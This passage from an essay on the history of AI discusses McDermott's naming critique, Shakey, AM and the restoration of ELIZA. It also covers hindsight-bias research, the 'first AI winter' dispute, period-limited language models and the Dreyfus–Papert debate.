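MIT's laboratory expected to build on SHRDLU. The contents list of its *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* includes polishing the language program, giving it more powerful problem-solving and moving on to stories. But Winograd soon stopped work on SHRDLU and began a system based on different principles. In his *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974), given in Tokyo in March 1974, he concentrated on unsolved problems and sketched a new way of representing knowledge. Someone who had seen only SHRDLU's dialogue would have expected him to add more words and objects.

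### McDermott's renaming test

*Winograd's SHRDLU*, an admiring description on a Cardiff University website, states that the program "really understands this world". Winograd had put quotation marks around "understand" when he summarised his thesis.

Drew McDermott, who later warned of an "AI winter", thought that his colleagues used "wishful mnemonics" far too freely, and he admitted to the same fault. McDermott (1976) used the term in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* for names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the central passage, which says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher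 could convince anyone that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

The test works because a computer makes no use of what a name means to people. If someone consistently replaced every name inside SHRDLU with a code, the program would move the same blocks as before, and a reader would have to judge each part by what it did. The name of the procedure for picking up a block would be easy to justify, since the procedure puts the simulated hand on a block and lifts. Calling a procedure UNDERSTAND would require much more evidence, and the evidence available is that SHRDLU turned a limited range of sentences into the right actions. The name "fear", which PARRY's makers gave to a number in the program, would be even harder to justify, since "alertness" would have suited it about as well.

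McDermott's best example was GPS, an early program by Newell and Simon. In a passage that C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes, he wrote that by 1976 the initials meant only "a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but that the original name, "General Problem Solver", had caused a lot of needless excitement.

Researchers can reply that these names are just shorthand and that programmers need memorable names. Mitchell accepts that experts know the difference but thinks the shorthand still misleads the public and can influence the experts' own thinking. She applies the same warning to the names of tests. After programs beat the human score on a test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a headline said that a Microsoft model had outperformed humans in natural-language understanding. Under a different name, the same test score would have made people ask what the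 questions were.

McDermott also mocked the phrase "only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented". As Ireson-Paine summarises the pattern, a researcher builds version I, identifies its faults, and then behaves as though that were the same as having written version II. This discourages further research, since other people have little reason to build something that seems to exist already.

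### What Shakey could do

Readers of Michie's account of SRI's robot, Shakey, can easily mistake a requirement for a result. He wrote that if one of the robot's plans went wrong, the system "must be capable of recovering" and, where possible, of mending the plan. This requirement isn't evidence of how often the robot recovered.

SRI's researchers described Shakey more specifically. It worked in a few connected rooms with plain walls and dark baseboards, which made the edge of the floor easy for its television camera to find. The rooms held large boxes and wedges with flat sides. The camera's picture was about 120 by 120 points. A radio link connected the robot to a large computer that did nearly all the computing.

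The most influential part was STRIPS, the planning program. Michie illustrated the problem it faced with a much simpler robot, a blind hand in a world with two places, "here" and "there". The hand has to carry a red object from one to the other. Describing this task in formal logic requires "frame axioms", statements of everything an action leaves unchanged. For instance, letting go of one object does not move the others. Michie wrote that even in this toy problem, the extra statements made automatic deduction unmanageable.

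STRIPS avoided most of them. For every action, the programmers listed the facts that had to be true beforehand, the facts the action made true and the facts it made false. The program left all other facts unchanged. If Shakey pushed a box from one room to another, the program changed the locations of the robot and that box, and needed no statement about the other boxes. It then searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal.

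In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson reported how long their program STRIPS took to plan tasks for the robot Shakey. It needed about a minute to plan how to push three boxes together, and about two minutes for each of two other tasks. One of these was to turn on a light, and the plan had the robot climb onto a box to reach the switch. Shakey ran on wheels and could not climb onto anything, so the plan existed only inside the computer and did not show that the robot could do the task.

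A year later Fikes, Peter Hart and Nilsson described a version that stored successful plans in a general form and reused parts of them. Without reusing plans, it took about three to 14 minutes of computing to plan a solution to each of their test problems. With reuse, the slowest of those problems took less than five. This was real progress in planning, but the details they published also show how small the problems were. The robot, which Life had imagined exploring the moon, needed several minutes to work out how to move boxes between rooms whose layout its programmers had already given it.

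### AM's mathematical discoveries

AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 Stanford thesis, made a more startling impression. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and produced numbers, addition, multiplication and prime numbers. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that it seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep".

AM kept a list of possible tasks, each with a priority, and repeatedly took the one at the top. It used rules of thumb to carry out tasks and to suggest new ones. For example, it got from lists to numbers by starting from the definition of equal lists. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. AM deleted the comparison of first items, so the test checked only whether both lists ran out at the same point, meaning they had the same length. AM then looked for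 a standard form that would make all lists of the same length identical, and got one by replacing every item with the same symbol. A list of three such symbols could serve as the number 3.

AM found the primes later, after it had found multiplication and, by reversing it, divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it examined numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

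Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called the performance of Lenat's program AM impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". They compared the general account in Lenat's thesis with the detailed rules in its appendix, and often had to guess what the program had done. Lenat had replied to an earlier version of their article in 1982. He said that he strongly agreed with their main point, that looking at his old code again made him shudder, and that he wished they had picked somebody else's program.

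| What the critics questioned | Lenat's answer in 1982 | How the point stands |
|---|---|---|
| How AM handled the rules that suggested new tasks | It kept them in one long list and ran them all when the top priority fell too low | Ritchie and Hanna had guessed correctly, but the thesis was unclear |
| Whether the program kept its rules separate | The appendix listed 242, but the code had about 150 chunks, some very large | The thesis made the program look tidier than it was |
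| What the thesis meant by "hacks" | Knowledge about writing short programs in the language Lisp, with nothing specific to mathematics | Someone would have to check the code |
| Whether the simple control scheme was real | Yes, and the complexity was all in the rules | Probably right, but it moves the mystery into the rules |

Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They put most of the difficulties down to miscommunication but conceded that the thesis had left out some of AM's rules, an omission they considered the most serious fault. A reader who tried to rebuild AM from the thesis would have failed without knowing why.

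Lenat and Brown's explanation of AM's success was more interesting than their defence of the thesis. AM made new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a definition often gives another meaningful one, as when equal lists became lists of equal length. In a language where that definition took two pages, deleting a line would usually have produced nonsense. The choice of language therefore deserves some of the credit for the discoveries. It also helps explain why AM ran out of ideas. Lenat and Brown say that AM could not invent powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up, and such rules do not match Lisp as closely as mathematics does.

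The central complaint, that readers could not tell from the thesis where AM's success came from, still holds. Lenat needed years of further work to explain it. But nobody has shown that the discoveries were fake. Cyrano, a discovery program that Haase built at MIT, also progressed from operations on sets to numbers. The result therefore probably did not depend on a trick hidden in Lenat's code, although Haase knew which concepts he hoped to see.

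It is less clear how much a person helped during the runs. In a 1977 paper, Lenat wrote that a user monitored AM as it ran but rarely gave it input. Even rare input could matter if it came when the program was about to start on something unproductive. Someone also had to pick out "numbers with exactly two divisors" as worth noticing among AM's other output.

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed. That is a little harsh on Lenat, who did more than most. Haase observed that researchers usually drop an AI project after brief attention and a handful of examples.

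Such experiments may now be possible. In his thesis, Lenat told readers where to find the program on Stanford's computers and invited them to "steal" it. He later said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched the web for the file names in the thesis and found the files in the SAILDART archive, where they had been behind a password while Lenat was alive. White_Flame describes the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

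The recovered program may not be the one in the thesis. white-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of the main files is much newer than the others and that Lenat had split another in two. Older versions survive in the archive, and Stanford's library has a printout from December 1975, Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975), which could help match them. AM's successor, EURISKO, was found in the same place and already runs, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for starting it on a revived version of the programming language Lenat used. White_Flame had not yet run AM when announcing the find. A proper test would run AM with nobody at the keyboard until it stopped producing anything new, and would count the worthless concepts along with the primes.

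### Running the old code

The restoration of ELIZA is a good model for such a test. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at MIT in the 1960s. It carried on a typed conversation by finding keywords in the user's sentences and rearranging the words into replies. With its best-known script, DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's 1966 article about it included a conversation that the user opens with "Men are all alike".

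For decades, most people who thought they had tried ELIZA had used an imitation, so anyone who judged Weizenbaum's claims by what they saw was testing a different program. Bernie Cosell wrote one imitation in Lisp after reading Weizenbaum's article, and it spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobby magazine printed another by Jeff Shrager, in the simpler language BASIC, and thousands of home computer owners copied it. Researchers came to believe, wrongly, that Weizenbaum had written the original in Lisp.

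In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original ELIZA program among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, explain how they got it running. They typed in most of its roughly 2,600 lines by hand because scanning software could not read the faded print. They ran the code on a simulated IBM 7094, the computer Weizenbaum had used, with its original operating system. Several functions were missing. They found no documentation for one of them, so they worked out from the rest of the code that it had to sort characters into 14 classes, and wrote a replacement. The program then crashed after the first sentence because of a missing zero. It finally held a conversation on 21 December 2024.

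The restorers already knew from reading the code that this was not quite the version in the article, because it lacked some features that Weizenbaum described. They had no sample conversations for the scripts attached to the printout, so they used the 1966 script, with its printing errors corrected, and typed in the user's side of the published conversation. The replies matched the published ones except in two places, both because of a missing feature. In the first, "I'm depressed" produced gibberish and could lead to a crash, so they typed "I am depressed" instead. In the second, the program printed "= DIT" where the published ELIZA had replied sensibly.

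That is strong evidence that Weizenbaum's program produced the conversation he printed, but not that the conversation was typical. The same archive box contained many unpublished conversations, and Weizenbaum had edited many of them by hand. Comparing those with the restored program's output would show how much he had tidied them up.

Running the program also revealed things that readers of the article could not have known. ELIZA crashed when someone typed a number, as in "you are 999 today", because the program treated the number as a memory address. Lane and colleagues think this fault would have been very hard to find by reading the code. They also found a working "teaching" mode that let users add and change rules during a conversation. Weizenbaum had mentioned this mode in one sentence, and it explains the program's name, which he took from the flower seller who learns to speak like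 a lady in *Pygmalion*.

The restorers did not fix the number fault. About 96 percent of the code that now runs is exactly as they found it, and they documented the rest. This matters when judging the original, because a repaired program might succeed where Weizenbaum's failed.

People have since revived older programs in the same way. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) describes running the Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon's 1956 theorem-proving program, with more than 99 percent of its code taken from a 1963 RAND report. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. This record is unusually informative because it includes the 14 failures, which are as useful for judging the program's ability as its neatest proofs.

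The revival also led to a historical correction. Shrager's paper, from March, repeated the familiar story that Newell and Simon brought a working program to the Dartmouth workshop. By November, the introduction to a revised *Executable Archaeology* (2026) described the program as not yet running completely on any machine. *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming* (2026) adds two more revivals, of a 1961 program by Simon that wrote other programs and of KBEmacs, a programmer's assistant from 1984. The work used Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Such tools should make it much easier to check other old programs if their code survives.

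### A checklist for demonstrations

1. Can someone else run the program? The authors should publish the code, any script or data it needs, and a note of which version produced the results.
2. Who chose the examples, and when? A complete record of a session with a stranger at the keyboard is much better evidence than a dialogue that the programmer refined line by line.
3. How often did the program fail, and on what? A count of successes means little without the number of attempts, and crashes and nonsense belong in that number.
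4. How much of the work did the programmer do? This includes writing the rules, choosing a language or a toy world that suits the task, stepping in during a run, and picking out the good results afterwards.

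## Guarding against hindsight

Anyone who reads AM's code or runs ELIZA today already knows that neither program led to a thinking machine. Nobody can fully ignore that knowledge, and it makes the disappointments of the 1970s look more predictable than they were. Psychologists have studied this hindsight bias for half a century, along with outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Their experiments suggest that trying to judge fairly does little to prevent either bias.

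### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding study on hindsight in 1975. A medical journal later reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four possible outcomes. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, who had only about 12,000 men but knew how to fight in the mountains.

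One group read the account without an ending. Four other groups each read it with a different ending, which Fischhoff presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Each group had 20 students, and the table shows their average estimates.

| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who believed this ending |
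|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across four events. In every one, believing an ending raised students' estimates of its likelihood, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Their beliefs also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on average. Those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1, and those who had read no ending rated it 4.3.

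Two follow-up experiments came closer to what a historian does. In the first, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they had not. In the second, he asked them to guess how students who did not know the ending would answer. In both, the estimates for the ending they had read were still too high, by 9.2 and 8.7 points, and trying to set the outcome aside had made hardly any difference.

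Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and two of the first four balls drawn are blue. If the fifth is blue too, it makes sense to think the urn probably contains more blue than red. The failure of machine translation in the 1960s is likewise good evidence that translation was hard, but not evidence that people in 1960 could have known this. A historian who claims they could have known needs to find the reasons they had at the time.

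### Misremembered forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memories of their own forecasts. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, the researchers asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after a trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

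For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67 percent among those recalling their forecasts after about two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The effect of the delay is less certain than these figures suggest, because one class answered about both trips and counts twice in the second figure. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent of students generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had.

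The students also forgot how often they had been wrong. They believed that 10 percent of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But of the events they remembered rating below 30 percent, they believed very few had happened. A researcher whose memory works this way, as Minsky's may have in 1997, will remember few surprises in their career.

Some students had made no forecast beforehand and tried to reconstruct what they would have said. They made similar errors. Few people who judge the AI of the 1970s today wrote down a forecast at the time, so most are more like these students.

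### Good decisions that turn out badly

Outcome bias can distort a judgment even when everyone agrees on the odds. In the first experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

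Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher than those that turned out badly. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias, as did the four who thought they had ignored the outcomes.

The students might have credited a successful physician with extra knowledge, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reported a replication of the first experiment, with 692 people, in which successful decisions again received better ratings.

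John McCarthy lost £250 to David Levy in their chess bet, but the loss does not prove that the bet was foolish. At even odds, it was a good bet if, in 1968, a program had a better than even chance of beating Levy within ten years. The main evidence on that question is how well programs played in 1968 and how fast they were improving. Similarly, Harpy's success in 1976 does not prove that Newell's study group had set sensible targets for speech recognition.

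Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If Simon's reasons for his twenty-year forecast had been lost, its failure would be some reason to suspect they were weak. The more of his reasoning a historian can read, the less the failure should count.

### How large the effects are

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of the time someone who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than someone who doesn't. With no bias, the figure would be 50 percent. An earlier analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation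 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an average effect of 0.60 among 890 people. The failure with more evidence is Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), in which 431 Brazilians showed no clear difference between foresight and hindsight, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The other failure, Pinto (2024), has a nearly identical topic and summary, so the two may report the same data. The bias is well established, but the 10.8 points of 1975 should not be treated as a constant.

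Fischhoff's students each read between one and four short passages, whereas a historian of AI may spend years with the documents. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. But Roese and Vohs conclude in *Hindsight Bias* (2012) that expertise gives no general protection. They also report that the bias grows as people find a more coherent explanation of what happened, and looking for such explanations is part of a historian's job.

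We can therefore safely assume that professional historians of AI, like other people who know an outcome, struggle to imagine not knowing it. Any estimate of how strongly this affects them is an extrapolation, so there is no basis for adjusting their conclusions by a fixed amount such as ten percentage points.

### Was there a first AI winter?

The usual story of AI in the 1970s is that researchers promised too much, failed to deliver and lost their funding around 1974, in a "first AI winter". Such a tidy sequence makes the outcome feel inevitable. Roese and Vohs warn that people often settle on the first plausible cause and stop looking for others.

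Some of the best-known evidence for the story comes from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history, which quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that many researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Moravec said they had promised DARPA too much in one proposal and felt unable to promise less in the next. He knew the people involved because he had been a student at Stanford in the 1970s, but he also knew the outcome by the time he gave this account.

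Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes "a dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. They put more weight on technical difficulties, such as methods that worked on small problems but were far too slow on larger ones. They use "AI winter" for the slump after the expert-system boom of the 1980s. Nilsson thought a boom began in about 1975.

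In his 2023 Communications of the ACM column, Thomas Haigh disputes that the first AI winter happened at all. His main evidence is that membership in SIGART, the AI special interest group, nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. It had roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, so it grew by about 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and 23 percent a year during it. SIGART's parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than 50 percent from 1969 to 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

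Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of English books. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, a period often described as a golden age, but recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. He adds that nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's main conference in 1977, and that American researchers founded a national association in 1979.

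None of these figures measures funding. Joining SIGART was cheap, and its members included people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. The phrase count includes books by critics. If total funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978 while membership nearly tripled, funding per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds, and many researchers would have felt short of money even as the field grew. Haigh calls his figures only a first step. They rule out a shrinking community, but research funds could still have been scarce.

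Haigh accepts that there was a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, according to a summary of an interview with him by the podcast network TWiT. In his column he suggests that people from these laboratories shaped the field's memory because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. That is plausible, but Nilsson is an exception. He worked at SRI, another of the most prominent laboratories, and remembered a boom.

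The funding cuts also had more complicated causes than the usual story of unkept promises suggests. Haigh points out that in 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred ARPA from paying for work without direct military relevance. ARPA had previously supported well-connected laboratories without competitive review or any commitment to specific results, so these laboratories had a lot to lose whether or not they had kept their promises. ARPA's new director demanded a military customer for the speech work, which fits this explanation, but disappointment with the results probably played a part too.

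The evidence best fits the view that a few famous laboratories lost easy funding, for several reasons including broken promises. It does not support an AI winter across the whole field. Britain is a separate case, and Haigh says it remains unclear whether the attack on Michie's laboratory there led to wider cuts abroad.

Hindsight bias may explain some of the story's appeal, but it doesn't explain the whole dispute. Better funding records could settle much of it. Hindsight is a bigger danger when someone also claims that the cuts were inevitable or that researchers should have foreseen them. The slump after the 1980s boom may also have encouraged later writers to look for an earlier slump, though this is only a guess.

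### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to prevent it. According to *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff found in 1977 that the bias persisted even when he told people about it and asked them to avoid it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review, also reports that warnings have no discernible effect. A historian's promise in a preface to judge the past on its own terms therefore does little to prevent the bias without a method for doing so.

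The best-supported method is to write down reasons why things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which physicians saw a patient's symptoms, several competing diagnoses and the correct answer. Those who had to give a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, though they still showed some. Someone judging Simon's 1960 forecast could note that people then had good reasons to expect a lot by 1980, since a program had already proved dozens of theorems in logic and computers were rapidly becoming faster and cheaper.

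Two or three reasons why another outcome was possible are enough. People who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the other outcome was never likely, which makes hindsight bias worse. An imagined alternative can also worsen the bias if it supplies a neat explanation of what happened. For example, the claim that the speech project would have succeeded if ARPA had paid for five more years makes the actual result seem like the inevitable effect of one decision.

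Roese and Vohs call listing alternatives consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects. The most likely explanation is that the second analysis combined different kinds of attempts, including some that don't work. Listing alternatives takes five minutes, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is modest.

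Using only documents from the time has less direct experimental support. The 2025 review says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Written forecasts solve the problem that Fischhoff and Beyth found, because nobody has to remember what was predicted. But the historian still chooses which passages to quote, and knowing the outcome affects that choice, as it affected the students' ratings of how cautious the British officers were.

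Firschein and colleagues (1973) remarked that theorem-proving programs could not ignore irrelevant facts. This now looks like a clear warning about the whole field, but a reader in 1973 would have found it in the same paper as dozens of optimistic forecasts. One safeguard is to fix a rule for choosing documents before reading them, such as taking every article on AI in a particular newsletter from 1970 to 1974. Such a rule would not recover the forecasts that cautious people never published, but it would stop a historian from collecting only the warnings that came true.

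Hiding the outcome from raters removes hindsight bias, but it is hard to find raters who don't already know the outcome. Everyone knows that machines could not do all human work by 1980, but few people know which of ARPA's speech systems did best in 1976. A researcher could give engineers the plans for Harpy, Hearsay-II and HWIM, without the names, and ask how likely each was to meet the targets. Telling a randomly chosen half of the engineers the results first would show how much hindsight changed their answers.

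Having raters work separately exposes vague questions, as it did with Albright's panel, but it cannot remove a bias that all the raters share. Fischhoff's students answered individually, and the average of 20 answers was still too high. Eight historians who know how the 1970s ended may agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

### Language models with a cut-off date

A language model trained only on text from before a certain date might seem ideal for judging forecasts from that time, because its training data should not include later events. Asking an ordinary model to answer as if it were 1972 is no substitute, because its training data covers the following decades and may be the source of any apparent foresight in its answers.

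The best-known model of this kind is Talkie, which its makers trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Events after 1930 were harder for the model to predict than earlier ones, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, as one would expect if its training text really stopped at the cut-off.

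However, text from after the cut-off can still enter the training data. An old book may carry a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model describes a second world war as unlikely. A model's answers can therefore suggest no knowledge of an outcome even when its training data included information about it.

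Training a model to hold a conversation can also let in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade Talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this inevitably made Talkie less true to its period. One earlier version spoke in modern-style lists after this training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care with their model, TypewriterLM. They taught it to answer questions using examples in which every word of the answer, apart from a few common words such as "the", had to come from a passage written before 1913. They concede that they still could not eliminate every leak of later material.

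The other obstacle is limited ability. TypewriterLM got 43 percent of a set of easy school science questions right, while a smaller modern model got 77 percent. Part of the gap may come from questions that assume later knowledge, but a judge of old research proposals would need to reason far better than TypewriterLM does.

A suitable model for the AI of the 1970s may not exist. Luo and colleagues and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) list models with cut-offs up to 1963 and from 1999 onwards, but none in between. Those that reach 1963 are small and cannot hold a discussion. Copyright is one likely reason for the gap. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as their cut-off because American works published by then are out of copyright. Under the same rule, most books from 1972 will stay in copyright until 2068.

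A developer could license newer text or start with government reports, which are mostly free to use. The model might help to estimate what an informed reader of 1972 would have expected, if the developer first tested it for leaks and checked its forecasts on less famous events. But it would be trained only on the writing of people who published, so its forecasts about AI might be bolder than those of the field as a whole.

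## How verdicts on Dreyfus and Lighthill have changed

The best-known sceptics of AI in the 1970s were the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the applied mathematician James Lighthill. People who know how disappointing the decade was may judge them too kindly, but their forecasts can be graded by the same rules as Simon's. Most of those forecasts looked good in 2000. By 2026 Dreyfus's boldest claims had failed, while some of Lighthill's more cautious ones had come true on schedule.

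### What Dreyfus claimed

Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Brey dates Dreyfus's report to 1964, the year of the talk it grew out of, but the report is dated December 1965.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quoted Simon's 1957 forecasts and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. In his own comparison, he found early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving and translation. A chess program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned how complicated language was. The builder of a geometry program had wrongly forecast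 in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

Dreyfus explained the difficulties by pointing to three things that people did and programs did not. First, people use information at the edge of awareness, which he called "fringe consciousness". A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking each piece in turn, because a vague sense of the whole board draws attention to it. Second, people tell the essential from the inessential. Before their program planned proofs in logic, Newell and Simon had themselves sorted its operations into essential and inessential ones. Third, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean pressing up close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos.

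He took his best example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know the pen is a playpen because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need the countless facts that people know about the world.

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activities into four areas. He thought computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses, but only a small part of complex formal tasks, such as chess. He called the fourth area, which included ordinary language and the recognition of distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for digital computers.

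It is less clear whether Dreyfus was criticising the programs of the 1960s or digital computers as such. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, though he thought simulating the brain this way would take too long. But he also argued that digital computers need definite, separate pieces of information and "by definition" cannot tolerate ambiguity. To settle the meaning of one word, a computer would have to settle the meanings of all the other words in its context, which depend in turn on the first. He concluded that people and computers should work together in the short run, and that intelligent machines would have to be "non-digital automata".

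Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules, an approach later nicknamed "good old-fashioned AI". Armstrong and colleagues think he meant that AI itself had limits, and they disregard his later statement that he had never called its achievements impossible. The 1965 text favours their reading, because in it Dreyfus asked for different machines rather than different programs.

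Dreyfus broadened his attack in his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that researchers had taken four things for granted: that the brain works like a set of switches, that the mind follows rules, that all knowledge can be written down formally, and that the world consists of independent facts. He added that human intelligence depends on having a body and human needs. Dreyfus (1992) was more careful in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He considered the attempt to build general intelligence out of rules and facts a failure, but acknowledged that nobody had proved it impossible.

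### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who took the other side of Levy's chess bet, replied to Dreyfus with a long and very rude memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay only just beyond what programs could already do. He thought the first was useless to researchers unless somebody could say where the limit was. Against the second, he complained that Dreyfus relied on anthologies of early work and had no measure of progress. A chess program had recently beaten Dreyfus, and the memo's contents list has a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess" followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus".

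His best objection to the third claim was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity could do. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung phone sold in 2015 was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704. The neural networks that now handle language would have been far too slow to be useful on the computers of 1965, though speed does not explain all the later progress.

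Papert also found the mistake in the argument about ambiguity. A symbol can be definite, he wrote, even when the number it stands for is not. Later language models illustrate this. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers and adjusts all the lists over many steps, based on the other words. The list for "pen" can start as a mixture of meanings and move towards "playpen" under the influence of "toy box". Each number is definite at every step, but the model never has to settle the meaning of one word before processing the next, so Dreyfus's circle does not stop the calculation.

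Papert was less convincing when he said, "There is no stagnation." Chess programs were improving, but the ALPAC committee had reported two years earlier that there was no prospect of useful machine translation. Papert and Dreyfus each generalised from the field that supported their own argument.

Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about whether a computer could play ping-pong. Dreyfus had argued in 1967 that a computer could not reasonably be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough. Papert replied that this was a routine engineering question on which existential philosophers had nothing to offer. Papert was right, although it took engineers about twenty years to show it. A robot at Bell Labs was playing by the late 1980s, and in 2024 one built by Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human opponents.

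He insisted that he was judging Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. He wrote that his maiden Aunt Agatha also believed that machines could never be like people, and expressed it just as well. On this view, Dreyfus deserves more credit than Aunt Agatha only if his reasons were better.

### Later judges of Dreyfus

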